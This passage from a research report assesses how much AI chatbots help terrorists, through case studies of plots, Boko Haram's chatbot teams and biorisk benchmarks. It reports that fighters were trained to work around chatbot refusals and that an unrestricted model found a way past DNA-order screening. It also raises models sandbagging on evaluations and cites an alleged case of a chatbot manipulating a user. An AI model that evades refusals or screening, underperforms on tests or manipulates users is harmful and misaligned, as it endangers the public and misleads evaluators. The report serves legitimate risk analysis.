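This division is helpful because it splits the argument about whether AI can teach tacit knowledge into three smaller ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably disagree most about the third kind, communal knowledge. Sandbrink treats it mainly as the combined contents of several disciplines, which an AI trained on their literature might have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also includes the habits of a particular team, which wouldn't be in any training data. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* similarly argues that assessments of AI often overrate written knowledge and underrate the work of connecting one stage to the next.

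AI might also make the team unnecessary. Sandbrink points out that the difficulty of coordinating many people in secret held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and probably terrorists as well. If AI agents and laboratory robots let one person do the work of ten, that person would avoid some of the organisational problems that ruined Aum's efforts, because there would be fewer colleagues to mislead each other and fewer people who could go to the police.

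Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that technology will do much to lower the barriers to bioweapons. George Mason University (2024) summarises her view that new tools, including AI, create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve. This has often been true of laboratory equipment, which still needs someone to set it up and notice when it goes wrong. It is less certain for a tool that can explain how to use other tools. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* admires her book but disagrees with its optimism that future biotechnology won't do much to erode the barriers.

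Neither side can settle this from events in the 1990s. Researchers have since tried to measure it with knowledge tests and, in 2025, a laboratory trial of 153 novices. Sandbrink also describes an effect that such tests would miss. If AI makes difficult laboratory work look achievable, more people may attempt it, and one of them may succeed.

### How much one case can settle

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and years to work but still failed to make a biological weapon, which shows that those resources are not always enough.

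It is much harder to tell which problem made Aum Shinrikyo fail. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that the cult had several problems and any one of them might have been enough to stop it. Even if it had solved one, its next attack might still have failed.

Some invented numbers show why both sides can be partly right. Suppose a group like Aum had a 0.1 chance of having the right written knowledge, a 0.1 chance of having enough practical skill, and a 0.1 chance of being organised well enough to use them:

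0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

A chatbot that raised the first number from 0.1 to 0.9 would make the group nine times as likely to succeed, which fits Sandbrink's argument. The group would still fail 991 times in 1,000, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. A more capable group might have a 0.5 chance of having the practical skill and a 0.8 chance of being organised well enough. The same chatbot would raise that group's chance of success from 0.04 to 0.36, also a ninefold increase, and make it a serious threat.

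Aum may be a poor guide to the groups that matter most. Bleek thinks it failed as much because of its own bungling as because of the difficulty of the weapons, and that later groups may be less inept. He also warns against generalising from such a strange case. The only other known non-government attempt of its kind was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at an army laboratory, who would already have had the experience that Aum lacked. The opposite results of these two cases fit the idea that practical skill matters, but two cases can't show how much.

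The cult's persistence also makes the case less reassuring. It kept returning to biological weapons after each failure, and eventually substituted chemical weapons, of which sarin alone killed 20 people. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism had been a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If a chatbot had told him early on how hard the biological work would be, he might have switched sooner.

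The authorities didn't notice the biological attacks when they happened. Japanese investigators later paid more attention to the chemical programme because it had caused casualties. The details of the biological programme came out mainly through interviews with prisoners years later. If the cult had never used sarin, its biological attacks might not be in START's database. The 28 known biological attacks and attempts may also leave out other groups that failed without hurting anyone.

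## Plots of 2025 and 2026 in which attackers used chatbots

Aum Shinrikyo's attacks came decades before chatbots, so we can only guess whether one would have helped its scientists. Since the start of 2025, some plotters have used chatbots, but this evidence is very new. As late as July 2025, Hall (2025) still used the future tense, writing in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, an official review of Britain's terrorism laws, that terrorists "will" exploit generative AI and describing seven kinds of harm that might follow.

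### How many plots there have been

The ICCT study of October 2026, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, covers only plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters used generative AI for the operation itself. It leaves out the many more militants and sympathisers who use AI to make or spread propaganda. ICCT's count of "at least eleven" plots is consistent with the twelve that the study analyses, and "about a dozen" is a fair summary.

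The dozen AI-assisted plots counted by ICCT are a small share of known plots. ICCT's count covers every ideology, two continents and almost two years, while European Union governments reported 24 completed or foiled jihadist attacks to Europol for 2025 alone. The true number of AI-assisted plots is probably higher, because a plotter's chats become public only if investigators obtain them and choose to mention them. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) notes that security agencies often don't release this information.

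Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation that monitors extremists online and tests how often chatbots refuse their requests, keeps a broader tally. By July 2026 its tracker listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant", according to *The Handler Was the App*, by former US counterterrorism official Dexter Ingram. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker's total is much larger than ICCT's partly because it includes mass violence as well as terrorism.

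Here, "linked to" means only that people who had used AI killed more than 70 others, some or all of whom might have died anyway. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare plotters who used chatbots with similar plotters who didn't, but the list contains only AI users.

Even with a comparison group, the answer could easily mislead. Teenagers are probably more likely than older plotters to ask a chatbot for help, and European authorities stopped 30 of the 31 recent plots that involved minors. AI-assisted plots might therefore fail unusually often because more of the plotters are teenagers. Differences in reporting could bias the answer in the opposite direction. After a deadly attack, investigators search everything the attacker owned and journalists report what they find, whereas a quiet arrest may produce one line in a court document. Chatbot use would then be easier to find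 in plots that succeeded.

### What individual attackers asked for

Four cases give an idea of the range:

| Case | Help the attacker reportedly sought | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Information about explosives and firearms | An explosion; only the attacker died |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Writing a manifesto | A stabbing at a school |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making | A deadly explosion |
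| Montreal, August 2026 | Planning, according to police | An arrest before any attack |

Three of the four plots ended in violence, but this is not evidence of the usual success rate, because attacks get far more publicity than arrests.

The Las Vegas case was the first of these to become widely known. On New Year's Day 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a vehicle outside the Trump hotel, and it exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had provided only information that was already public, along with warnings against illegal activity.

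If that is right, the uplift in the strict sense was small, since the soldier could have found the same facts with a search engine, though the chatbot may have saved him time. His training in the army's special forces could also have mattered more than anything a chatbot told him. An FBI official said the death appeared to be a suicide, and some definitions of terrorism would exclude the case.

In Pirkkala, the link between the chatbot and the violence was even weaker. DW reports that the 16-year-old attacker wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates. The chatbot helped him explain himself, which might make the attack more attractive to imitators, but it is hard to see how this help made the stabbing easier.

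The New Delhi case is closer to what people usually fear. According to McElroy, Tech Against Terrorism concluded that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT before the explosion near the Red Fort. But research is only a small part of acquiring a weapon, and the cell may have had other sources of knowledge.

The Montreal case shows how little the public often learns. Police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive and alleged that the teenager had used AI "in the potential planning". They have released no other details. Someone coding this plot could record that AI was involved and that police foiled it, but not which stage AI had helped with.

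Across these cases, attackers used chatbots for at least three kinds of help: technical information, planning and writing. Only the technical help resembles what most AI misuse evaluations test.

### Boko Haram's AI teams

The most detailed evidence concerns Boko Haram, an armed group that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009 and has split into two rival factions. One is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's global network, and the other is usually known as JAS. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy who has studied the movement for almost a decade, interviewed former members of both factions and published her findings on 10 July 2026.

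Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine says the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. News reports disagree about when the interviews took place. The Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026, while France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the most recent in mid-2025. The date of the AI use matters more, and eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* puts it mostly in 2023 and 2024, with one interviewee able to describe events in 2025.

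The former fighters said that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to ISWAP's camps from 2023 onwards and taught selected commanders to use chatbots, including how to deal with refusals. Between 30 and 50 leaders and chosen fighters reportedly attended one session. A former ISWAP member recalled a projector and a big screen. The trainers also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and stayed available to answer questions afterwards. Members of JAS said they had also been trained, through different jihadist contacts.

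Both factions then set up dedicated teams, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves. They sent questions to a commander or team member, who asked the chatbot and sent back an answer. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) attributes these rules to the leaders' wish to keep control.

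A team like this can carry on if a member who knows how to get useful answers from chatbots dies or defects. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills across its branches. This is an inference, as her interviews covered only Nigeria.

Before attacks, the teams asked AI for help identifying captured military equipment, repairing weapons and designing explosive devices. Some former members also mentioned drones. During operations the teams asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they used AI to review what had gone wrong. One man said the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and had once lost 60 of them. He said it had learned from AI that 20 well-coordinated fighters were sometimes better.

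Any competent officer could have given that advice, so it is a weak test of what AI knows, but the group apparently had no such officer, or had one and didn't listen. The same might be true of many of the questions. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that research has concentrated on what models could do in theory, while the fighters used AI as an everyday assistant for whatever problem came up.

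The chatbots refused some requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. Former members said the refusals were manageable because trained users kept trying and could ask the foreign trainers for help. The study can't show whether the same persistence would work with today's models. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* reports that AI companies have released several new versions since then and generally say the safeguards are stronger.

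### The trench jumps

In one episode reported worldwide, trenches around a military base had stopped an ISWAP attack by motorcycle. The group's commanders had seen a film in which a motorcycle jumped over a bridge, and they asked a chatbot how their riders could do something similar. The riders then practised.

Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. If those 26 were all the trainees, more than two-thirds of them died. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but in this case the group went through trial and error even with AI advice.

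In Kenney's terms, the chatbot supplied *techne*, and the riders had to acquire *mētis* for themselves. ISWAP could lose fighters while acquiring it because it had plenty of them and somewhere to train them. A cell in a European city would probably be finished if it lost even one member this way, and neighbours would notice its members training on motorcycles.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Ingram writes that the fighters took the base. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) says only that a later assault reportedly cleared the trenches. It provisionally matches the episode to an attack on the town of Kukawa in November 2024, relying on a Nigerian news report that doesn't mention AI and whose web address describes a "decisive defeat of Boko Haram in Kukawa". If that match is correct, the fighters got past the stage that had stopped them before but still lost the battle.

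### How far to trust the former fighters

Juelich's study relies on what people remember and are willing to say. Ingram points out that it has no server logs or forensic evidence, and no proof that the fighters became measurably deadlier. According to HSToday, Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

A defector who helped build bombs may prefer to give AI some of the credit, and one who wants to be useful to a foreign researcher may exaggerate. Because the factions tightly restricted access, some interviewees may also have been repeating what the AI teams told them. Juelich's long experience with the group and her repeat interviews would have helped her catch inconsistencies, but she couldn't determine from them whether a bomb really was more powerful.

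Even honest witnesses could be wrong about the cause. The people who taught the commanders to use AI came from the same networks that had long passed on weapons skills and battlefield tactics. If the group's bombs improved after the trainers' visits, the trainers' own expertise might explain more of the improvement than the chatbots do. A former commander who was in a camp in 2024 would have had no good way to tell the two effects apart.

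Google disputes the technical side. A spokesman told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an interest in saying so, and its denial doesn't cover the other companies' chatbots the fighters used. But Google is better placed than a former fighter to judge whether Gemini's answers were any good. Both accounts could be right if the fighters were impressed by advice that an expert would find thin.

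Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the study's interviews fit what his own work had begun to find. But in November 2026 the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, published another report on ISWAP's technology, also based partly on interviews with former Boko Haram fighters. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), its core finding is about commercial drones, satellite communications and locally made weapons. Chatbots may therefore matter less to ISWAP than readers would think from a study devoted to them.

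It would be a mistake to apply these results to the plots in START's or Nesser's data. Boko Haram is an insurgency that holds camps and fights an army, and police detection hardly affects it because the police can't reach it. Better tactics or better bombs would therefore help Boko Haram more than they would help a man planning an attack from his bedroom.

### Efficiency or transformation?

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI and that it makes them more efficient, but doubt that it transforms terrorism. CSIS points out that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and that groups often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Most groups also lack the elite scientists and engineers who could get the most out of advanced technology, and experimenting with it exposes them to infiltration. Ingram summarises another part of the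 CSIS argument, which is that amateurs fail because of stress, carelessness, lack of money or having nobody to trust, problems that a chatbot doesn't fix.

Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, use the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists usually adopt technologies that are cheap, simple to use, easy to get and available off the shelf. The theory explains why terrorists have shown more interest in commercial gadgets than in exotic weapons. Chatbots are also cheap, simple and available to anyone with a phone, so the theory predicts that terrorists will adopt them quickly, though it casts doubt on whether they will use them for anything exotic. Boko Haram fits this pattern well. Some former members said the group had been open to mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI stayed conventional, and ADF Magazine reports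 that neither faction has acquired CBRN weapons.

The reply to the sceptics is that small gains add up. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, conceded to DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he thinks the models make it quicker and easier to find, so people who lacked time or ability can get further. He also distinguishes between finding a bomb-making manual and having a bomb-making coach. Juelich's report makes a related point, that improvements in an organisation's recruitment, intelligence and procurement can reinforce each other. ASIS International quotes it as saying that together they enabled operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That fits poorly with the study's caution about what AI made possible, and the interviews are weak evidence for so strong a claim.

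Suppose, for illustration, that a plot takes ten weeks to prepare and that the police have a 5% chance of discovering it each week. The plotter has about a 60% chance of finishing his preparations unnoticed. If a chatbot saves him two weeks, his chance rises to about 66%. An armed group that attacks repeatedly could also use the saved time to attack more often. It can manage about five attacks a year at ten weeks each, and six or seven at eight weeks each, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed.

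These gains depend on which weeks the chatbot saves. Two weeks of reading at home probably carry little risk of discovery, so saving them would hardly help a lone plotter. He is more likely to be discovered while looking for materials or accomplices. GovAI's argument about detection therefore matters to the dispute, because a chatbot that replaced a risky conversation would help him more than one that replaced a search engine.

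Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, thinks this replacement has partly begun. He told DW that ChatGPT now gives some lone attackers the support that virtual planners in conflict zones used to provide. He doesn't think this will make attacks more successful or necessarily more frequent. He expects more of them to involve AI in some way, as would happen with any technology that most people use. If he's right, the counts from ICCT and Tech Against Terrorism could keep rising for years without terrorism becoming more dangerous.

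The sceptics' case is weakest on whether chatbots lead more people to attempt attacks, because their arguments about dependable weapons and incompetent amateurs concern plotters who have already decided to attack. Emily Klein of Moonshot, which counters online threats, told DW that chatbots can validate people's grievances and encourage beliefs they already hold, though she sees no clear evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists.

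An American lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini convinced a Florida man that a truck was carrying the chatbot's body and gave him the mission of intercepting it. In September 2025 he drove, armed, to a storage facility near Miami's airport, but no truck came, and he killed himself a few days later. Ingram, who describes the case, stresses that the allegations are unproven. Google says that Gemini repeatedly identified itself as AI and directed him to a crisis line. If the allegations are true, tests of technical knowledge would have missed the danger, because the man's plan needed no such knowledge.

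### Chat logs as evidence and as warnings

So far, the chat records that companies hold have mostly helped investigators after the event. According to DW, an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly contain chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for approval of their ideas. In a California arson case, the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire.

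A written conversation with a chatbot about a target might be especially useful as evidence of intent in a planned stabbing, because having a kitchen knife doesn't prove it. If prosecutors obtained the conversation, they might be able to act earlier, including in cases involving minors.

In the clearest case of a warning that was not passed on, OpenAI decided not to report activity that preceded the Tumbler Ridge school shooting of February 2026, carried out by an 18-year-old. DW reported that by July the province of British Columbia was preparing to sue the company over its failure to report the activity.

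None of the four cases in the table is publicly known to have come to light through a company's referral. Three were attacks, and in the fourth case the Montreal police have not explained what led them to their suspect. Successful referrals, like informants, may be hard to see because companies and police have little to gain by telling plotters how they were caught. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that it relies on automated safeguards, its own threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships.

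Deciding what to report is difficult because plotters are rare. A hypothetical company has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its system flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 of the others. If the company reported everyone flagged, the police would receive about 100,000 names, and fewer than one in 1,000 would belong to a real plotter. Any system that searches a huge population for a few dangerous people has this problem. Human reviewers can shorten the list, but they may discard the conversation that mattered, as seems to have happened with Tumbler Ridge.

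Companies must also decide when to intervene, much as police have had to decide for decades when to make an arrest. A company that closes an account at the first alarming question stops helping the user but also loses sight of them, and they can go to another provider. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one provider do little if others don't care about safety. Closing the account without telling anyone is like ending an investigation just after finding a suspect. But if companies reported everyone who asked alarming questions, most of the people they reported would not be planning anything.

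Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where government officials with security clearances and representatives of AI companies could share information. At present, if a company sees suspicious behaviour and an intelligence agency holds classified reports on the same person, they have no safe way to combine what they know. The centre could also test models in secret against the ways terrorists actually use them. It would help most in countries where the police can act on a warning. In northeast Nigeria, a company that identified one of Boko Haram's AI teams could close the team's accounts, but there might be nobody able to arrest the members.

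## Biology knowledge tests and planning exercises

Attackers in the recent cases asked chatbots about explosives, tactics and manifestos, but the best-known capability evaluations are about biology. Biological attacks are rare, but companies test for them because a successful one could start an epidemic.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked at how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Its report, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), found that the companies relied most on question sets that a computer can grade. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common public sets, WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, test potentially dangerous knowledge. The third, LAB-Bench, covers biology research in general.

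### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Academics and technical consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). They first worked out how an attacker might use an AI model, then wrote questions about what that attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

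The set they describe has 4,157 questions: 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. (Ho and Berg count 1,273 biology questions, presumably in a later version.) Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guessed would get about 25%.

It is a "proxy" because publishing the most dangerous questions would have helped attackers. Its questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. The writers also removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information and later used them to check the public set. Two openly available models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more dangerous knowledge, though two models is a small sample.

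The chemistry questions are sorted into topics that roughly follow the stages of a plot:

| Topic of the chemistry questions | Questions |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 130 |
| Making, purifying and checking the agent | 119 |
| Deploying it | 65 |
| Getting materials | 41 |
| Avoiding detection | 15 |
| Miscellaneous | 42 |

Fewer than 4% of these questions are about avoiding detection, the stage at which many real plots ended. Some of the gaps in WMDP are deliberate. In biology, for example, it includes nothing about releasing a pandemic virus beyond what the history of past attacks already covers. More questions on detection might not help much, because a plotter who boasts to strangers can still get caught, even if the model knows a lot about police work.

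In 2024, GPT-4 correctly answered 81.6% of WMDP's biology questions, 59.7% of its chemistry questions and 51.8% of its cybersecurity questions. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP largely *saturated*, meaning the best models scored so high that the test could barely distinguish them. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models in science, reports that several models now match or beat experts on the biology questions.

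Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They never meant a high score to show that a model was dangerous, because it may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order. A high-scoring model may also have memorised the answers, since many of the biology questions came from freely available papers that were probably in its training data. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, and suggest this is because the writers also wanted to help researchers develop ways of making models "unlearn" hazardous information.

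### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. Most of its 322 questions concern what to do when an experiment has gone wrong, and many include images. The test leaves out openly hazardous material. It belongs to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also tests new models for AI companies before release. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent AI model.

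VCT was designed to have questions whose answers people couldn't simply look up, so much of it covers unwritten know-how of the kind that Sandbrink calls weak tacit knowledge. This makes it a harder and more relevant test for a language model than WMDP, though it still can't measure manual skill.

In the format Zhang describes for tests of this type, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out exactly the true ones. A random guess succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements, which have 16 possible combinations, and about 0.1% of the time with ten, which have 1,024.

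The format also explains why human experts score so low. If an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all the statements right on a six-statement question is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. An expert can therefore know the subject well and still score in the twenties.

| Who took the test | Score on VCT |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, on their own specialties and with internet access | 22.1% |
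| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | About 54% |

The o3 model beat 94% of the expert virologists. GPT-5.5 beat all of them, and SecureBio had already found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did too. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, also places Beam among the strongest models, but it used only the 107 questions without images, from a version of the test that now has 279 questions. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable.

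Outscoring every expert is less decisive than it sounds, partly because experts often answered only some of the questions. In the comparison Zhang describes, they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally talk to colleagues, look at the samples again and try something else. The models are clearly very good at answering difficult written questions about laboratory problems, but a plotter would first have to notice the problem and describe it correctly.

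Refusals can lower a model's score even when it knows the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens, but did well on the few it answered. Zhang's study scored refusals as zero on one set of virology tasks. This makes sense for measuring the help a user would get, but not for measuring what the model knows. SecureBio therefore tested the OpenAI models with their biology filters switched off.

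Ho and Berg thought VCT was much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. In one part of LAB-Bench, for instance, models have to find errors that the test's designers added to published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could just use the correct published version. VCT was also the only one of the three that models had not largely saturated by mid-2025. Models still get nearly half of it wrong, but no higher human score is left to compare them with. A rise from 54% to 70% would show that models had improved, but nobody knows how much more useful they would be to an attacker.

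### Can a novice get the answers out?

A model's own score doesn't show what a novice could do with the model, because the novice might ask the wrong question or fail to notice a wrong answer. Zhang's study tested novices directly on computer-based biology tasks, giving some of them AI models and others only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

That is a large effect, but the ratio doesn't show the starting accuracy. A rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% both give a ratio of about 4.16. In the first case the novices still get most answers wrong, and anyone relying on their answers for a long piece of work would probably fail at some point.

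The ratio also can't apply to everyone. In the invented example from the start of this report, a novice with a 0.1 chance of having the know-how had a 0.6% chance of succeeding overall. If AI multiplied the novice's chance of having the know-how by 4.16, the overall chance would rise to about 2.5%. A plotter who started with a 0.8 chance of having the know-how could increase that chance by a quarter at most, because it can't exceed 1.

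Even the novice's gain depends on the assumption that accuracy on a computer carries over fully to practical know-how. Some of that accuracy surely doesn't, because the tasks required no physical work. Researchers tested physical work separately in a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices.

### Planning exercises

Planning exercises come closer to a plot than a quiz does, because people have to decide what they need and in what order. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the early ones:

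| Exercise | Participants | Compared with internet alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not published | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

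The 2023 exercise could not measure uplift, because every group had AI and nobody knew how they would have done with a search engine. RAND fixed this by randomly assigning groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Graders scored each group's plan for a biological attack, and the groups with a model did not score significantly higher.

RAND's result doesn't prove that AI didn't help, though people have often read it that way. The participants worked in groups, so the graders had far fewer than 45 plans to compare, and an exercise that small can easily miss a large effect. For example, if three of seven groups with AI wrote a good plan and only one of seven groups without it did, the AI groups would have done three times as well. But if AI made no difference and the four good plans fell among the 14 groups at random, a gap at least that large, in either direction,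 would still appear more than half the time.

RAND presented its findings as exploratory and did not rule out that later models would help more. Models have improved a lot since then, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. It established the internet comparison that later work has used.

Anthropic's May 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 measured how much the model helped people plan, on paper, to acquire a biological weapon. The results influenced the company's decision about whether the model needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its safety policy at the time required these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. Ho and Berg report that people with only the internet scored 25%, and that Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that score.

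The threshold was five times the 25% baseline, or 125%, so no model could have reached it if scores stopped at 100%. The scale may have gone higher, but Anthropic's description didn't give its range. Anthropic also didn't publish the grading rubric, so outsiders couldn't tell what someone who scored 25% was able to do.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections anyway. It called this a precaution and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The trial was one of about ten biology evaluations that the company considered. Others in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) include expert red-teaming (in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help), long virology tasks and LAB-Bench.

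*ChatGPT agent* describes a similar choice. OpenAI treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. In both cases the company acted because its tests could no longer show that the model was safe, which is a much lower bar than showing that it was dangerous. That seems reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it means the decision to add safeguards isn't evidence that a novice with the model could have built a weapon.

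### The stages these tests miss

Ho and Berg raise two objections on behalf of people who doubt that chatbots make biological attacks much more likely. One concerns somatic tacit knowledge, or physical skill, which neither written questions nor planning exercises can test. The other concerns equipment and premises. Virologists point out that a suitable laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Anthropic's 2025 trial may have covered how to plan for this, but a plan doesn't show that someone could actually get the laboratory.

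Ho and Berg don't fully accept either objection. Virologists who discuss these risks don't generally treat physical skill as the main obstacle, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI lets amateurs make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out. They largely agree with Anthropic's decision.

Ho and Berg are more critical of how little the companies publish. AI companies have a reason to test weakly or report less than they find, since a worrying result brings delays and restrictions. Publishing some details would help attackers, but publishing the range of a scoring scale probably wouldn't. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg could find no published biology evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

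Peppin and colleagues, who include researchers at two AI companies, argue that access to information is usually an early stage of a biological attack, and that harm requires someone to make the agent and release it. In late 2024 they knew of no study that had measured how better information from a language model affects the later stages. They wanted researchers to analyse every stage of an attack, including the materials, specialist skills and laboratories it requires.

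Their paper claimed that language models give no meaningful advantage over the internet. That claim rested on small exercises with models from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang's result now contradicts it, at least for work on a computer. The paper's criticism that nobody had connected information to the later stages is now only partly true. Laboratory trials have since tested hands-on work, but they don't cover finding materials in secret or releasing a weapon.

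Most of the American plots that START recorded ended because somebody noticed the plotter. These critics mention detection only in passing and concentrate on what a plotter has to make or obtain. But a laboratory that is "difficult to acquire without being noticed", as the virologists put it, is an obstacle partly because of detection. A test could cover materials, skill and delivery perfectly and still leave detection out.

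### How the test designers reply

Li and colleagues expected the objection that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck, and gave three answers:

- The bottleneck may not last, because automation, outsourcing and community laboratories are making equipment and materials easier to get.
- Some knowledge helps with the other stages, for instance knowledge of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders.
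- Knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected harm even if the other bottlenecks stay the same.

The first answer is a good reason to keep measuring knowledge. If the physical stages become easier, knowledge will matter more, and years of past scores would then be useful. But this is a forecast, and it doesn't show that knowledge scores measure today's risk.

The arithmetic in the third answer is correct. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing ten people gives 0.01 expected deaths, and the same chance of killing 1,000 people gives one. But the chance probably won't stay the same, because more dangerous weapons tend to be harder to make. As far as anyone knows, Aum Shinrikyo harmed nobody with its biological weapons, but it killed people with its chemical ones. Knowledge that leads a plotter to attempt something too ambitious could lower the expected harm.

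The second answer responds to the critics most directly, and some evidence now supports it. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its learned refusals on a task about how companies screen DNA orders. The model found a known way past certain screening systems on most attempts. SecureBio says the method would be inconvenient for a real attacker, and the version that OpenAI planned to release refused the task. The result shows that a model's knowledge can be relevant to acquiring materials as well as to laboratory work, but not that a person could receive the order, use it and avoid attention.

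SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* takes another approach. It accepts that the tests don't measure the real bottlenecks well, and places them second on a ladder of evidence:

1. Theoretical arguments that AI could increase the risk
2. Evaluations of what models know and can do on a computer
3. Trials of whether people with AI do better in a real laboratory
4. Actual attacks or near misses

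A knowledge test costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model. A large laboratory trial costs millions, and a new generation of models may be out by the time researchers publish the results. SecureBio compares its tests to cell experiments in drug research, a cheap step between theory and human trials.

SecureBio also argues that tests can rule out risks. If a model clearly lacks some piece of knowledge even after evaluators have tried hard to get the best from it, it probably can't teach that knowledge to an attacker. This is the best of the replies because it holds even if acquiring know-how is only one of many stages in a plot.

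How reassuring a low score is depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get a high one. A company could deliberately lower its model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, or the model could detect the test and underperform. A low score also may not last if anyone can download and retrain the model. When Li and colleagues made models unlearn hazardous knowledge, one model's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the score expected from guessing. But in a cybersecurity version of the experiment, further training restored the lost performance.

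A bigger difficulty is that the leading models no longer do badly on these tests. SecureBio's argument worked well for the models of 2023 and still works for weaker ones, but it can't rule out a model that outscores every expert. It also never covered the other kinds of help. A model that failed every virology question could still encourage a plotter, or answer a question he would otherwise have asked an informant.

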